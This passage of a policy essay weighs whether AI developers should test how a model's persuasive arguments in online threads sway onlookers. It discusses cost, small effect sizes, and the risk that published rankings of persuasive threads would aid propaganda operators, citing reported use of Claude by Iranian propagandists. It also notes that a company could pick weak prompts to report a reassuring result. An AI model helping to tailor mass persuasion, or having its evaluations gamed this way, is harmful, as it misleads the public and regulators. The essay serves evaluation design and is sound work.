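The simplest objection is cost. The stage-two wages of about £32,000 are small for a leading AI company, but they are only part of the total, and a smaller developer might not be able to afford even one run of the experiment. Repeating the whole experiment for each release would also be wasteful when the previous model's results were similar.

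A more serious objection is that the likely effects are too small to detect. Field evidence suggests that AI persuasion has much smaller effects in ordinary life than in the laboratory, so a company could spend heavily and learn only that the effect on onlookers is somewhere between slightly negative and modest. The money might do more good in testing AI capabilities related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be disastrous.

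The test would still be useful for ruling out large effects and for checking whether a model becomes much more persuasive when told to aim its arguments at the onlookers. Neither use requires detecting a shift of 0.025 points. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to add onlookers to the partner tests they already run, once per major generation of models and again if a new release is clearly more persuasive than the last.

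The remaining danger is that the test becomes a guide to mass persuasion. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements' effects differed by small but meaningful amounts, so a campaign could gain by testing several and using the best. A list of AI threads ranked by their effect on onlookers would give an operator the same advantage without the expense of testing.

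Some people would use it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Secrecy would mainly hinder operators who can't run their own experiments, since well-funded ones already can.

Developers could reduce the risk by publishing average effects for each model and condition while withholding the most persuasive prompts and the scores of individual threads. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the withheld material under confidentiality rules. Otherwise, a company could choose weak prompts and report a reassuring result. The team that trains the company's models should not have access to the scores, because they could be used to train models to persuade. Some findings, such as evidence that short replies work as well as long ones, would help operators however carefully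 a company published them, though people who correct false claims in public could use them too.
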